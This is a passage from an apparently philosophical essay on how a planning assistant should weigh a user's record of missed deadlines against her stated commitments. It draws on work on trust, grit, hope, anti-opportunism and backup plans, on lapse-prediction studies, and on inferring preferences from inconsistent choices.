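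Their solution is that we expect other people to give us a certain place in their reasoning. In the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge finds her missing fiancé's ring in Ripley's room and takes it to the fiancé's father as evidence of foul play. He dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Marušić and White think he wrongs her chiefly by explaining her suspicion away instead of answering it. They compare him with a snob who decides, against the evidence, that a woman's Rolex must be fake. The snob's prejudice is offensive, but it isn't clear that his mistake about the watch wrongs her, because he isn't refusing to take her reasons seriously.

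In another of Marušić and White's examples, a rueful partner promises not to betray your trust again. You could believe them, distrust them, or work out that people like them, in circumstances like these, have a 60% chance of keeping their word. If you work out the odds, you are no longer believing *them*. Marušić and White claim that trusting a person is different from forecasting her behaviour, and that we are sometimes entitled to hope for trust. They don't think we wrong everyone we fail to believe, since some people are untrustworthy and some situations call for the objective attitude.

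Maya made her promise to the client, so the client is the one who can trust her or predict what she will do. Her assistant has a more modest duty, if it has one. Suppose she tells it that she will manage Friday this time because she has moved her other client's work to next week. An assistant that answers "40%" treats her behavior as something to predict and doesn't respond to her reason, much as Marge's listener did. It could instead confirm that Wednesday is now free and point out that Thursday isn't. This would address her reason and might also improve the forecast, since the old log came from weeks when she had both clients' work to do.

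### How much failure should lower confidence

Marušić asks people to stop predicting their own choices. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) let people keep predicting but change how quickly bad news should lower their confidence. Grit is perseverance in long and difficult projects. Morton and Paul suggest that people often abandon such projects because they come to doubt that further effort will succeed, not because they give in to temptation. Setbacks are evidence of likely failure, so it is not obvious how someone could persevere rationally.

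Their answer uses an *evidential threshold*, which is how strong evidence must be before a person changes her mind. They argue that equally rational people can have different thresholds, especially when predicting the distant future, where evidence is rarely conclusive. Accuracy comes first and rules out some thresholds. Among the rest, a person has reason to use the one that best serves her goals, and if perseverance serves them, her threshold should rise once she commits herself.

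For example, a student choosing between English, physics and political science can reasonably drop English after one disastrous grade. Once she has committed to physics, one bad exam should no longer be enough to make her quit. She changes how she studies and keeps a tally of bad results, and if they mount up, she should sharply lower her confidence.

Morton and Paul limit their argument in two ways that matter for planning software. The higher threshold doesn't apply to evidence a person already had when she committed herself. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes can't make a world-class running career plausible by resolving to have one. A higher threshold also isn't good for everybody. A student on a low income who persists with a course and fails it could lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to stay alert to early signs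 of failure.

Under these rules, Maya's log gets full weight because all ten reports came before Monday's promise. Friday is also close and fixed, so there is little room for reasonable disagreement. The account is more useful for the year-long exercise plan that Meta suggests for Muse. If a user misses three weeks in February, an assistant could keep the goal and move the sessions to a better time of day, even though a detached observer might already expect the plan to fail.

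Morton and Paul also object that Marušić's argument covers only what is up to us, and a new doctoral student can't yet know whether effort will be enough to earn the degree. Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, replies that things can be up to us to a greater or lesser extent. He compares a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine, and supposes that their odds are similar. The student can be reasonable, while the gambler almost certainly isn't, because only the student's efforts affect the result. She can also respond creatively to each rejection.

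Marušić adds that, if the threshold rises only for new evidence, the people with the most room for grit are those who looked least carefully before they committed. This awkward result bears on assistants. Maya would get much less benefit of the doubt from software that had analysed all her past deadlines before she spoke than from a friend who remembered them vaguely.

### Believing in someone else

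In *Believing in Others*, Paul and Morton ask whether we owe this generous way of reasoning to the people close to us. They consider the idea that a friend is "another self", whose goals we should treat as our own. But friends often pursue goals that we think foolish, and it would be patronising to be optimistic only about the ones we approve of. Nor can we owe optimism to everyone out of respect for their freedom, because many goals are competitive. If we become more confident that one runner will win a race, we must become less confident about the others.

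They conclude that we owe our friends something narrower, a presumption that their commitments are *sincere*. Their distinction between a rational and a diagnostic perspective resembles Strawson's. If Jorge says he is upset because his partner was inconsiderate, and his partner replies that Jorge is only hungry, the partner has switched to diagnosis. People who are close should make this switch only with substantial and specific evidence that something has gone wrong with the other's reasoning, such as self-deception. A pattern of past failures should not usually be enough by itself. People find it hard to believe they can change when the people closest to them are convinced that they never will.

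Paul and Morton think, however, that we can judge a friend's chances of success without wronging her, by assessing the evidence about her abilities, opportunities and self-discipline. They treat optimism about her prospects as permissible but not required. A pessimist can also be a good friend, by keeping her other options open and making failure less painful. An assistant can therefore fairly tell Maya "You've met four deadlines in ten", but not "You don't really mean Friday", at least when it is relying on a log, which isn't evidence of what she meant.

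### Does an assistant owe its user confidence?

Paul and Morton are writing about friends, partners, relatives, colleagues and mentors. They see nothing objectionable in guessing that a neighbour's New Year's resolution will fail. An assistant that has read Maya's email for a year knows more about her than most friends do, but that knowledge alone doesn't make it her friend. In *Interpersonal Hope and Loving Attention*, Rioux says that friends are willing to make sacrifices for each other that they wouldn't make for strangers, and expect the same in return. Maya's assistant sacrifices nothing when it clears her Wednesday, and she owes it no favours.

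A coach or a good secretary is a closer comparison. They work for someone's goals without necessarily being friends, and we expect them to take those goals seriously. This supports a duty to accept Maya's Friday as a real aim and to help with it, but not a duty to think she will succeed. The point about competition also applies especially to software, since the same assistant may serve two freelancers bidding for one job and can't favour both.

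But the case for a presumption of sincerity doesn't depend entirely on friendship. Paul and Morton are partly worried about how doubt affects the person doubted. If Maya's assistant keeps treating her plans as unreal, she may find it harder to make real ones, whether or not the software has beliefs. Whether assistants have this effect is an empirical question.

An assistant can encourage Maya without misstating her odds, but it has less freedom to do so than a friend has. Paul and Morton defend "positive spin", as when a doctoral adviser tells a discouraged student that referees can be careless and that successful scholars received similar rejections. They rule out doctoring or withholding evidence and permit spin only when the person has a real chance. A friend with a loose impression of Maya's habits can honestly lean towards the hopeful end of it, but an assistant that calculates her odds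 at 40% and displays 70% is giving her false information.

The assistant can choose which true things to mention. If Maya had started all four of her on-time reports by Wednesday morning, and none of her late ones, telling her so would be accurate, encouraging and useful. "I'm sure you'll make it" might encourage her, but it would be neither accurate nor useful.

### Hope in place of belief

Rioux proposes that friends should hope you will succeed. She thinks it is a mistake to search for a justified belief that you will. A friend who expects success against the evidence may lead you to waste time and money, and may fail to see you as you are. But it is not enough for a friend merely to accept that you are sincere.

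For Rioux, a hopeful person wants something, thinks it possible, and is disposed to keep the possibility of success in view, so that it stands out more than the odds against it. She borrows an example of two mountaineers who both give themselves a 50% chance of reaching the summit and want it equally, but who differ in what they attend to. Reinhold hopes to make it and is likely to keep climbing, while Hillary has lost hope and is likely to turn back.

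On this account, hope is justified only if the outcome is worth wanting and you are not in a position to know whether it will happen. Your reasons must also favour pursuing it on balance, so a better alternative can make hope inappropriate. Rioux treats one friend's expression of hope to another as an invitation to see the future in the same way, which the other can decline. She adds that the speaker may need standing to offer it, perhaps through a commitment to some shared value.

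Morton and Paul had already raised doubts about relying on hope, which they compare to keeping "two sets of books", one for what you believe and another for what you act on. They suggest that someone who believes her chances are very low but acts as if they were good is like someone who climbs a ladder she thinks is unsound. They think hope makes most sense when a person has no good alternatives, as in serious illness. Rioux's version avoids part of this criticism, because Reinhold's estimate never changes and because alternatives affect what is worth hoping for. But Rioux also holds that hope makes people more willing to take risks, and if Maya takes a risk with Friday, the client shares it.

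Rioux counts hope as an emotion, and there is little reason to think a scheduling program has emotions. But an assistant influences what Maya attends to, and it could apply Rioux's standards as the week goes on. On Monday she still has a good alternative in Tuesday, so the assistant should show Maya her record before she promises anything. Once she has promised Friday, finishing on time is clearly worth pursuing, so the assistant can show the outline and the free Wednesday first and keep the record one tap away. If she has written nothing by late Thursday and the job needs fourteen hours, she can tell that she will miss the deadline. Hope for Friday is then no longer justified, and the assistant should help her tell the client.

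## The view that some allowances are legitimate and others are excuses

A planning assistant could move Maya's dates whenever her record suggests she will miss them, or never move them for that reason. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, by Stephen White, looks for a rule between these policies. White thinks people have a duty to manage their own flaws, which requires forecasting them, but he also thinks a forecast can become an excuse.

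White first sets aside forecasts about the decision you are making now. If you are lying in bed deciding whether to get up, judging that you will probably stay there gives you no reason to do either, because your decision will settle the matter. A forecast can only help with a different, earlier decision. The odds that Maya will choose tidying over writing on Wednesday morning are irrelevant when she makes that choice, but they bear on what she should promise on Monday, because a decision made then may not last until Wednesday. Unlike Marušić, White sees no bad faith in admitting this. If Maya tidies on Wednesday, it will still be her own choice and her own fault.

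### A phone call, a secret and a pizza

White builds his rule on three examples with the same structure. In each, the person could follow the best course but expects not to.

| | Best | Second best | Worst | Reason for settling for second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's Day | Call your mother and be kind | Send her an email | Call and say something cruel | Her feelings are spared |
| Pierre's secret | Keep a friend's secret for good | Tell it now, to impress a popular crowd | Tell it later, to no purpose | Pierre becomes more popular |
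| The diet | Keep to the diet a doctor ordered | Eat the pizza served at lunch | Eat salad today and give up soon afterwards | The pizza is delicious |

Someone who weighed each outcome by its probability could recommend the email, the betrayal and the pizza. White accepts only the email. He concludes that selfishness doesn't explain the difference, since Pierre would still be wrong to tell the secret to cheer up someone with a similar embarrassment, and the pizza affects only the person eating it.

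He distinguishes the two cases by the reason for settling for less than the best option. You send the email to spare your mother's feelings, which is also part of why a kind call would be best. Pierre's reason is popularity, which he would have to give up to keep the secret, and his duty to his friend already outweighs it. Expecting to blab one day doesn't make popularity any more important, yet Pierre welcomes his own unreliability because it seems to let him have it.

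White calls his rule an *anti-opportunism constraint*. It can be applied in three steps:

1. List the reasons for preferring the second-best course to the worst one.
2. Strike out any that also favour the second-best course over the best. White calls these "ideally defeated", because they would lose if the person could rely on herself.
3. Settle for second best only if the remaining reasons justify it, given the risk of failure.

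The rule sometimes allows Pierre to tell the secret. If he expects that he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would damage his friend's reputation far more, he may tell it now. Protecting her reputation isn't a reason against keeping quiet for good, so it passes the second step.

White gives no numbers, but his rule can change the result of Maya's earlier calculation. With Tuesday worth 6 and an on-time Friday worth 10, she needed a 60% chance of delivering. Suppose 3 of Tuesday's 6 units come from free evenings, which she would lose by aiming for Friday whether or not she made it. Because free evenings favour Tuesday even over a successful Friday, White's rule excludes them. Tuesday then counts for 3 and the chance she needs falls to 30%, so her record of 40% is good enough to promise Friday. An assistant that stores a single score for each option can't make this correction, because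 it has no record of what makes up the 6. White notes that his rule would exclude nothing if all reasons were based on a single value, such as total happiness.

A reason that survives the second step may still be too weak. White says its strength depends on how likely failure is, and on whether it matters more to succeed or to avoid a botched attempt. He imagines Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. If Green goes in, he will probably walk straight out again without confessing, but confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway.

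### Patty's cigarettes

White then describes a case that his rule doesn't exclude. Patty is giving up smoking, has failed before, and has an almost full pack. She decides to keep it, because if she relapses she will have saved $10. Saving money doesn't conflict with giving up for good, so her reason passes the second step. But she doesn't seem to be taking her attempt seriously.

Throwing the pack away would be an *agency-supporting act*, meaning one that makes Patty more likely to follow through. Other examples are setting up an incentive, learning to direct one's attention, and asking friends for support. Such acts often have a downside only for people who fail, as Patty would have to buy another pack only if she relapsed. White also suggests that people should ignore or discount these downsides when the act is agency-supporting. Patty could still put a crystal ashtray in storage instead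 of throwing it away, since having it hardly affects whether she smokes.

White isn't sure the extra rule is needed. Throwing the pack away raises Patty's chance of success, so an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits may already favour it. If giving up is worth $10,000 to her, raising her chance by a tenth of a percentage point makes up for losing the $10 pack. It is therefore hard to find an example that the extra rule explains and ordinary weighing doesn't. Even so, White is inclined to think that keeping the pack is wrong for some reason besides its effect on the odds. On this view, someone committed to a difficult goal should first look for the plan with the best hope of success, and only then think about reducing the losses from failure.

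### Rules, rights and promises

Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, agree with White about the phone call and the secret but separate legitimate allowances from excuses differently, using a distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If a friend tells you not to move a prop because the shelf would fall, she is warning you about a bad outcome. If she tells you that you can't castle in chess because you have already moved your king, she is telling you that the rules forbid the move, however much it would help. Anscombe reserved the word "reasons" for good and bad outcomes, and called rules, rights and promises *logoi*. A $1,000 fee for dumping chemicals in a river gives a company a reason not to dump them, while a $1,000 fine costs the same but also means that dumping is forbidden.

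On their view, people may hedge about outcomes. Suppose a friend invites you to a wedding you would have to fly to, and you expect to back out from fear. You may decline, because you probably won't be there and your friend will have reserved a place for nothing. But if you have already promised to go and an equally attractive invitation arrives for the same dates, the fact that you would probably have missed the wedding anyway doesn't justify accepting it. Similarly, a dieter may eat a small snack now to avoid buying junk food later, but someone keeping a religious fast may not. Pierre's mistake is to treat his friend's trust as a benefit he will lose anyway.

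Most promises still allow exceptions. You may break a promise to attend an anniversary party if you learn that it will be at a Las Vegas casino, where you might return to gambling and ruin your family. Schwenkler and Bierson think this danger counts because, wherever it comes from, it is serious enough to justify breaking such a promise, unlike the pleasure of a different party.

People can also make rules for themselves. Suppose a former smoker expects to lapse when he meets an old friend who smokes terrible cigarettes, so he considers bringing a better brand. If he quit by resolving not to smoke, this plan is confused, because his resolution already rules out smoking for the sake of a nicer cigarette. If he quit only because he calculated that the harm to his health from each cigarette outweighs the pleasure, buying the better brand could be sensible.

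This account is more permissive than White's when only outcomes are at stake. Leanne's friend tells her a harmless secret and bets her $20 that she can't keep it for an evening. She expects to lose. She then gets a chance to cheer someone up by telling the secret, though the benefit is worth less than $20. Schwenkler and Bierson say she may as well tell it now. White's rule forbids this, since cheering someone up also counts against keeping the secret all evening.

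Schwenkler and Bierson give another example in which White's rule seems too strict. A billionaire will make a huge donation to charity if you train for a marathon and finish it, but to register you would have to miss your child's piano recital. You doubt that you would do the training. They find it incredible that White's rule doesn't let you count the recital as a reason to refuse. They concede that the example may mislead, because many people would think it fine to choose the recital even if you were sure of finishing. Maya's free evenings raise the same problem on a smaller scale. It is hard to see why she shouldn't count them before she has promised anything.

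The pizza example, however, fits awkwardly with Schwenkler and Bierson's account. A diet to lower cholesterol aims at an outcome, so their account should allow the dieter to hedge, but they agree with White that the dieter's reasoning is evasive. They could say that the dieter has made the diet a rule for himself, or that his low estimate of his own willpower is a rationalisation. They warn that people who only weigh pros and cons can very easily justify the next cigarette, which is partly why they recommend personal rules.

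### Forecasting someone else's conduct

Schwenkler and Bierson's more general objection is that White and Marušić break a principle of parity. If a friend asks you whom to hire, you should consider which candidates tend to let people down, and you should give your own tendency to do so the same consideration. Suppose someone offers you a well-paid job as a firefighter, and the next candidate is much braver than you. If you would count cowardice against another applicant, you should count it against yourself, even though being brave is up to you.

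White's rule permits that, so they add a detail to test it. You are also slightly weaker than the other candidate, but you would still take the job if you were sure of your courage. Public safety is now a reason to refuse the job even if you would be brave, so White would have to exclude it and ignore the danger from your cowardice. A defender of White could reply that only the danger from your weakness should be excluded, because only that danger remains however brave you are. This seems a fair reply, but it depends on how finely someone may divide up their reasons, and Pierre might divide his in the same way by saying that he only wants to avoid a *pointless* betrayal. White died in 2021, so any reply has to come from others. *Responsibility and the demands of morality* (2025), which Marušić co-edited, collects his papers.

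White objects to the attitude people take to their own flaws. An assistant that forecasts Maya's lapses is not excusing a flaw of its own, so it might seem free to count reasons that she is not allowed to count. Parity matters for assistants because, without it, Maya could get round White's rule by asking the assistant to choose the date, and would never have to admit that she wanted her evenings free.

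On Schwenkler and Bierson's account this loophole doesn't exist, because what may be weighed depends on what is at stake, not on whose weakness is in question. Before Maya promises anything, both she and her assistant can use her record to choose a date. Once she has promised Friday, neither may treat the likelihood of a lapse as permission to move the date for convenience. The assistant may still use the record to decide when to clear her calendar or warn her that she is falling behind. This leaves open what the assistant may do without asking her. Maya's promise also doesn't oblige the assistant to make her keep it, because on their view a rule against breaking promises forbids you to break your own but doesn't require you to stop other people from breaking theirs.

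*Trust and contingency plans* distinguishes two ways to prepare for another person's failure. The first, a "paternalistic" contingency plan, is to announce a penalty in advance to encourage them to keep their word. The second is an ordinary Plan B. Maya's client could reduce the fee for late work or have another writer ready. Her assistant could threaten to lock her social media accounts, which is meant to change her choices, or it could draft a note asking for more time, which leaves them as they were.

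### Keeping the plan and preparing a backup

A Plan B also lets Maya keep Friday as her aim while preparing to miss it, instead of hedging. Philosophers call a commitment *agnostic* when someone pursues a goal without believing either that she will achieve it or that she won't. This kind of commitment suits goals that depend on ability and luck as well as effort, such as a career that few people enter. It also explains why someone might reasonably spend money or time on a backup, which would be a waste if she were certain of success.

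The main plan and the backup create different obligations. Maya is committed to finishing by Friday, so she has to do what finishing requires and give up anything that would prevent it. Her backup is to ask the client for more time on Thursday morning if she has no complete draft by Wednesday night. Until then, she only has to keep that option open. She can reasonably ask a colleague to take over a meeting so that she can write, but it would be harder to justify asking him to keep next Monday free in case she is late. Software that stored "deliver on Friday" and "deliver on Tuesday" as two equal branches, and waited to see which came true, would lose this difference.

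Making a backup plan doesn't mean giving up the best course, so it avoids most of the objections from White and from Schwenkler and Bierson. But Patty's cigarettes are a backup too, and keeping them makes a relapse more likely. Experiments suggest that less tempting backups can have a similar effect. In one set, people randomly assigned to think through a backup plan then did worse at their main goal, apparently because they wanted it less. *Backup plan paradox* found a narrower effect. In a simulated negotiation with 204 participants, having a backup did no harm by itself, but people who saw theirs as highly useful performed worse because they were more willing to switch to it. A ball-throwing task with 160 participants gave similar results. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, and both tasks are very different from a week of writing. If the finding does apply to writing, a drafted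 apology is a safer backup for Maya than a Tuesday deadline that the client has already accepted.

*A backup plan for life* (Mlynski, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) found that having alternative life paths also made it easier to let go of a goal during an "action crisis", when a person is torn between carrying on and giving up. Whether that is a benefit depends on whether the goal was still worth pursuing.

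### Four of Maya's plans

Maya has promised the report for Friday, and her assistant suggests a private deadline of Wednesday evening for a draft. Both accounts allow this, because she isn't giving up the best course. The earlier date is an agency-supporting act. Schwenkler and Bierson would go further, since they say that if Professor Procrastinate's job obliges her to comment on the student's paper, she must agree and then immediately arrange whatever will make her do it. Maya's promise seems to call for similar precautions. If Wednesday is only a target, she can move it to Thursday morning when something better comes up, but if she has made it a rule, she can't move it just because she expects to break it.

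*A bigger restaurant budget.* The best course is for Maya to spend £150 a month, and the worst is to plan on £150, spend £250 and miss a bill. Budgeting £250 falls in between. White lets her count the fact that it would ensure the bills get paid as a reason for the bigger budget, because that fact is no argument against spending £150. She might also enjoy the extra dinners more without a warning on her phone, but that reason is ideally defeated. Keeping the £150 target and adding a £100 reserve would protect the bills just as well, so on White's view little remains to justify raising the target. Schwenkler and Bierson would first ask how Maya arrived at the £150. If she weighed dinners against savings, she can weigh them again in light of her record, and count the pleasure of guilt-free dinners. If the £150 is a rule she has set herself, the forecast doesn't entitle her to spend more, although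 she may still make sure that she can pay the rent. The assistant can't tell from a bank record which it is, so it would have to ask her.

Suppose Maya's £1,200 holiday requires a £300 deposit, which she will lose if she overspends on restaurants. Her assistant finds a £700 trip that she can cancel for free. White would let her count the avoided risk of losing £300 in favour of the cheaper trip, because she wouldn't lose it on the best course either. He would not let her count the £500 difference in price, because she has already decided the better holiday is worth it. Schwenkler and Bierson would let her count both, unless she had promised a friend to share the expensive holiday.

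The deposit also raises the question White left open. Having £300 at stake might help Maya cook at home, which would make paying it an agency-supporting act. With Patty, it hardly matters whether she weighs the possible loss or discounts it, since $10 is trivial compared with giving up smoking. But £300 is a large sum compared with a holiday, so the two approaches could lead to different advice. If the deposit improved Maya's chances only slightly, ordinary weighing would probably favour the cancellable trip, while White's extra rule might favour the deposit.

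Suppose Maya cuts her gym plan from four days a week to one. White's argument applies only if trying and failing is worse than not trying. If she would manage two of the four sessions, she would do better than by planning one, so she has no reason to plan less. There is a case for the smaller plan only if failing at four would make her stop altogether. Suppose she would keep up four sessions a week for six weeks and then quit, but would go once a week all year. That is 24 visits against 52, and since the aim is fitness, White would allow the cut. He wouldn't let her count the three free evenings as a reason for it, because they are the equivalent of the pizza. Schwenkler and Bierson would let her count them, provided she hasn't made four days a rule or promised them to a training partner.

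Neither account determines whether the assistant should suggest one day, two or three. That depends on how often Maya would go under each plan, and so far she has only tried four days.

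## What a record of missed plans shows about a person

Maya's 40% chance of delivering on time, treated as given so far, is an estimate from ten reports. By a standard statistical calculation, four successes in ten are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. In the earlier example, promising Friday made sense if her chance was above 60%, and her record doesn't establish whether it is. A longer record would narrow the range, and information about each week might show which reports are at risk. Researchers have measured how well lapses can be predicted in people giving up alcohol or cigarettes.

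### Forecasting a drink two weeks ahead

*Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* (Wyant, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) followed 151 people in Wisconsin who had stopped drinking one to eight weeks earlier and meant to stay abstinent. For three months, participants answered four short surveys a day about drinking, craving, stress, mood and risky situations. Each morning they also rated how likely they were to drink in the coming week. Statistical models then estimated the chance that a person would drink within a 24-hour period starting immediately or up to two weeks later. The researchers tested each model on people whose data had not been used to train it.

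A model's score was how often it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen period with a drink than to one without. Random guessing would score 50%, and Kadaboina's model of phone notifications scored about 69% on the same measure.

| When the 24-hour period began | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 91% |
| 1 day later | 89% |
| 3 days later | 88% |
| 1 week later | 87% |
| 2 weeks later | 85% |

These scores are good, but they probably overstate how well a similar model could pick out one person's bad days. Past drinking was the most informative input, and 67 of the participants reported no drinking, so some of the accuracy probably came from telling frequent drinkers apart from people who never lapsed. The models scored only 78% to 79% on a person's first lapse. The researchers also left out dry periods within a day of a drink, which are probably the hardest to classify. Maya's assistant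 already has a record of her frequent lateness, so it needs to predict which reports will be late.

The models also worked better for some people than for others. At two weeks, the score was 13 points lower for participants who were Hispanic or not White, though there were only 20 of them. It was 10 points lower for women, who made up half the sample, so a shortage of data can't easily explain that gap. Wyant and colleagues suspect that theories of relapse, and therefore their survey questions, fit men better than women.

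### Why most warnings can be wrong

A forecast that catches most lapses can still give mostly false warnings if lapses are rare. Businelle and colleagues summarise one method for predicting smoking lapses as catching 80% of first lapses with a false alarm rate of 17%. The method comes from *Using Intensive Longitudinal Data Collected via Mobile Phone to Detect Imminent Lapse* (2016), in which Businelle, Ma and colleagues calculated a risk score from six survey answers given by 92 people in Dallas during their first week without cigarettes. Having cigarettes easily available raised the score most, followed by being with someone who was smoking or having drunk alcohol in the past hour. A later app, Smart-T2, used the formula to estimate smokers' risk and send them tailored messages, according to *A Mobile Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*.

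Suppose that one period in ten contains a lapse. In 1,000 periods:

- 100 contain a lapse, and the method gives a warning in 80 of them.
- 900 contain no lapse, and the method gives a warning in 17% of them, or 153.

Only 80 of the 233 warnings are right, or about 34%.

The real figures were worse, because the 80% is a share of people and the 17% is a share of surveys. Of the 52 people who lapsed, 42 had at least one high score in the four hours before their first cigarette, which gives the 80%. If we count surveys throughout, the method flagged 67 of the 108 taken shortly before a lapse, or 62%. It also flagged 347 others, so only about 16% of its warnings were right. Businelle and colleagues had also chosen the weights to fit these same surveys, so the method might do worse with new people.

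Maya misses deadlines far more often than one time in ten, so a larger share of the warnings about her would be right. If 60 of 100 of her reports would be late, a method with the same 80% and 17% rates would correctly flag 48 and wrongly flag about 7. Nearly 88% of its warnings would be right, but an assistant that called every report late would be right 60% of the time. About a quarter of the reports the method didn't flag would be late.

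An assistant probably couldn't match those rates with the data it has, either. In the alcohol study, people reported their cravings four times a day and their confidence every morning. Wyant, Yu and Curtin (2026), in *Evaluating cellular communication sensing for lapse risk prediction during early recovery*, tried to predict drinking from the call and text logs of 144 people recruited for the same project. The logs alone scored 59%, even though participants had identified their regular contacts and said whether those contacts supported their recovery. A questionnaire completed at the start scored 69%, and adding the logs didn't help. Maya's calendar and email are more like those logs than like the daily surveys, although an unopened draft is better evidence about a report than a phone call is about drinking.

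Her restaurant budget should be easier to forecast, at least as a monthly total, because a bank feed records every meal. But a single dinner doesn't break a £150 budget the way a single drink breaks abstinence. Wyant and colleagues leave open whether their predictors would work for people who aim to drink moderately.

Everyone in their study wanted to abstain throughout, and the researchers excluded one person who didn't keep that goal, so any drink was a failure by the drinker's own standards. But when Maya spends £250, her assistant doesn't know whether she has failed to keep to her budget or no longer wants to.

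### One log, several explanations

Maya's six late reports could come from any of the causes described earlier: present bias, underestimated work, late figures from clients or a change of mind. They could also come from a disability such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which can make it unusually hard to start a task, keep track of time or remember an intention. Someone with ADHD may have only partial control over starting on time, so a late start may be partly a lapse and partly an obstacle. An assistant shouldn't diagnose ADHD from delivery dates, but it also shouldn't assume that a user who misses deadlines lacks commitment.

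The timing of Maya's work reveals less about present bias than one might expect. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone who decides each day until a deadline whether to do a task whose net benefit varies randomly from day to day. The person becomes more likely to do the task as the deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack prove that this pattern is compatible with any degree of present bias, including none, if the net benefit varies in a suitable way.

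For example, two freelancers can each write a report on Wednesday or Thursday, and finishing it is worth 10 on Friday. Each day is equally likely to be good or bad for writing.

- Ana has no present bias. Writing costs her 3 on a good day and 8 on a bad one. On a bad Wednesday, writing is worth 10 − 8 = 2, while waiting until Thursday is worth 4.5 on average, so she waits.
- Ben has a β of ½. Writing costs him 1 on a good day and 4.5 on a bad one. On a bad Wednesday, writing is worth −4.5 + 5 = 0.5 to him, while waiting seems worth about 3.6, so he waits too.

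Ana and Ben both write on Wednesday if it is a good day, and on Thursday whatever the day is like. Their logs look the same, although Ana is sensibly waiting for a better day and Ben is partly giving in to present bias. O'Donoghue and Schneider note that this research concerns a fixed environment with a single deadline. An assistant might therefore learn more by comparing what Maya does under different deadlines, or with and without an outline.

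More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the deeper difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions. They prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two, even for an observer who can already predict everything the person will do. At least three accounts fit Maya's log perfectly:

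- She wants to deliver on time and is bad at carrying out her plans.
- She wants exactly what she does, including the six late reports, and plans flawlessly.
- She wants to be late, and systematically acts against what she wants.

Only the first account sounds like a description of a person. But the second is simpler because it doesn't need to describe her biases, so choosing the simplest account doesn't lead to the first. All three also make the same predictions, so an accurate forecast is no evidence for one over the others.

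Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add "normative" assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Even Maya's statement on Monday that she means to finish by Friday is just more behaviour, and it is evidence of what she wants only if the assistant assumes that people usually want what they say they mean to do.

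### Reading preferences from inconsistent choices

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds assumptions of this kind into a program. The program models many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how heavily they discount the future, and whether they are naive or sophisticated about their own future choices. It calculates how likely each one would be to act as the real person did, and gives more weight to those whose predicted behavior fits better.

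In one test, a diner goes out three times, twice to a donut shop and once to a vegetarian café. On the way to the café, the diner took a longer route that avoided passing a donut shop, which makes sense for someone who wanted the café and expected to be tempted. The program gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought the diner preferred it. A version that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts, as the visit counts alone would suggest, and treated the café visit as random noise.

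That is only slightly better than a coin toss, and agreement with human judges doesn't show that either the program or the judges were right. The detour could also be explained in other ways. When Evans and colleagues told people less about the diner, some suggested that he had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Both the judges and the program then rated mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences as more plausible than temptation.

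Maya's equivalent of the detour might be booking a library desk for Wednesday or promising a colleague a draft. If she did either and was still late, she probably wanted to be on time. A naive Maya would see no need for these precautions, but she might leave a different trace, such as opening the draft on Wednesday morning and closing it ten minutes later.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine the same problem on social media. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps or may hope the host will take the bowl away, whereas if the bowl had held salad, the host would almost certainly be right to refill it.

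In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive self sometimes carries on automatically, and a far-sighted self decides the rest of the time. If someone wants to see ten posts on average, and each post has an 80% chance of drawing them automatically to the next, they will see fourteen. A platform that counts posts would conclude that they wanted all fourteen, but one that asked how many they had wanted to see could detect the difference. The researchers suggest several other signs, including whether people leave when the platform inserts a break and whether they voluntarily turn on tools that limit their use. They add that a designer needs some understanding of how a break affects people, which can't be learned from the data alone.

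### Evidence that would help with Maya

Similar signs would help to distinguish the possible causes of Maya's late reports.

| Cause | Regret afterwards | Response on Monday to a binding commitment | Timing of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Wishes she had written on Wednesday | Accepts if she foresees the problem; sees no need if she doesn't | Free days go by, then a rush |
| Underestimated work | Wishes she had allowed more hours | Sees little use for it, since she already puts in the hours | Starts on time and overruns |
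| Outside constraints | Blames the delay, not herself | Refuses to risk a penalty for someone else's lateness | Misses follow late files |
| ADHD | Often strong, even when she tried hard | May want structure but not penalties | Misses in many parts of life, including things she enjoys |
| Change of mind | Little or none | Accepts on Monday, then asks to be released | Misses follow news or a better use of the day |

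Each of these signs can mislead. Regret depends on how things turn out, so Maya may feel none about a wasted Wednesday if the client didn't notice, and plenty about a sensible decision if the client was angry. Asking her on Wednesday evening, before she knows how the client reacted, would be better. Accepting a commitment is clearer evidence than refusing one. Someone who asks for a penalty on late work probably expects to be tempted, but someone who refuses may not foresee the temptation, or may just have an unpredictable week ahead. Timing is most useful alongside other records, such as when the client's files arrived and how long Maya had the draft open.

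The assistant could also learn from making small changes, as a platform can learn from inserting a break. If an outline gets Maya started, the problem was probably starting. If she finishes whenever the assistant blocks out fourteen hours, she was probably underestimating the work. For the restaurant budget, the assistant could ask her to confirm each booking the next morning. If she often cancels, many of those dinners were probably impulsive. If she keeps the bookings and enjoys the dinners, the £150 target looks doubtful. With only ten reports, such comparisons would be slow and uncertain, so the assistant should also ask her why she was late.

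### Which of Maya's preferences should count

Suppose the evidence suggests that Maya spends £250 because dinner is tempting in the moment, and that she wishes she spent £150. The assistant still needs a reason to side with the wish. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such a person could be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. In their model, they assume without argument that the far-sighted self's preferences are the real ones.

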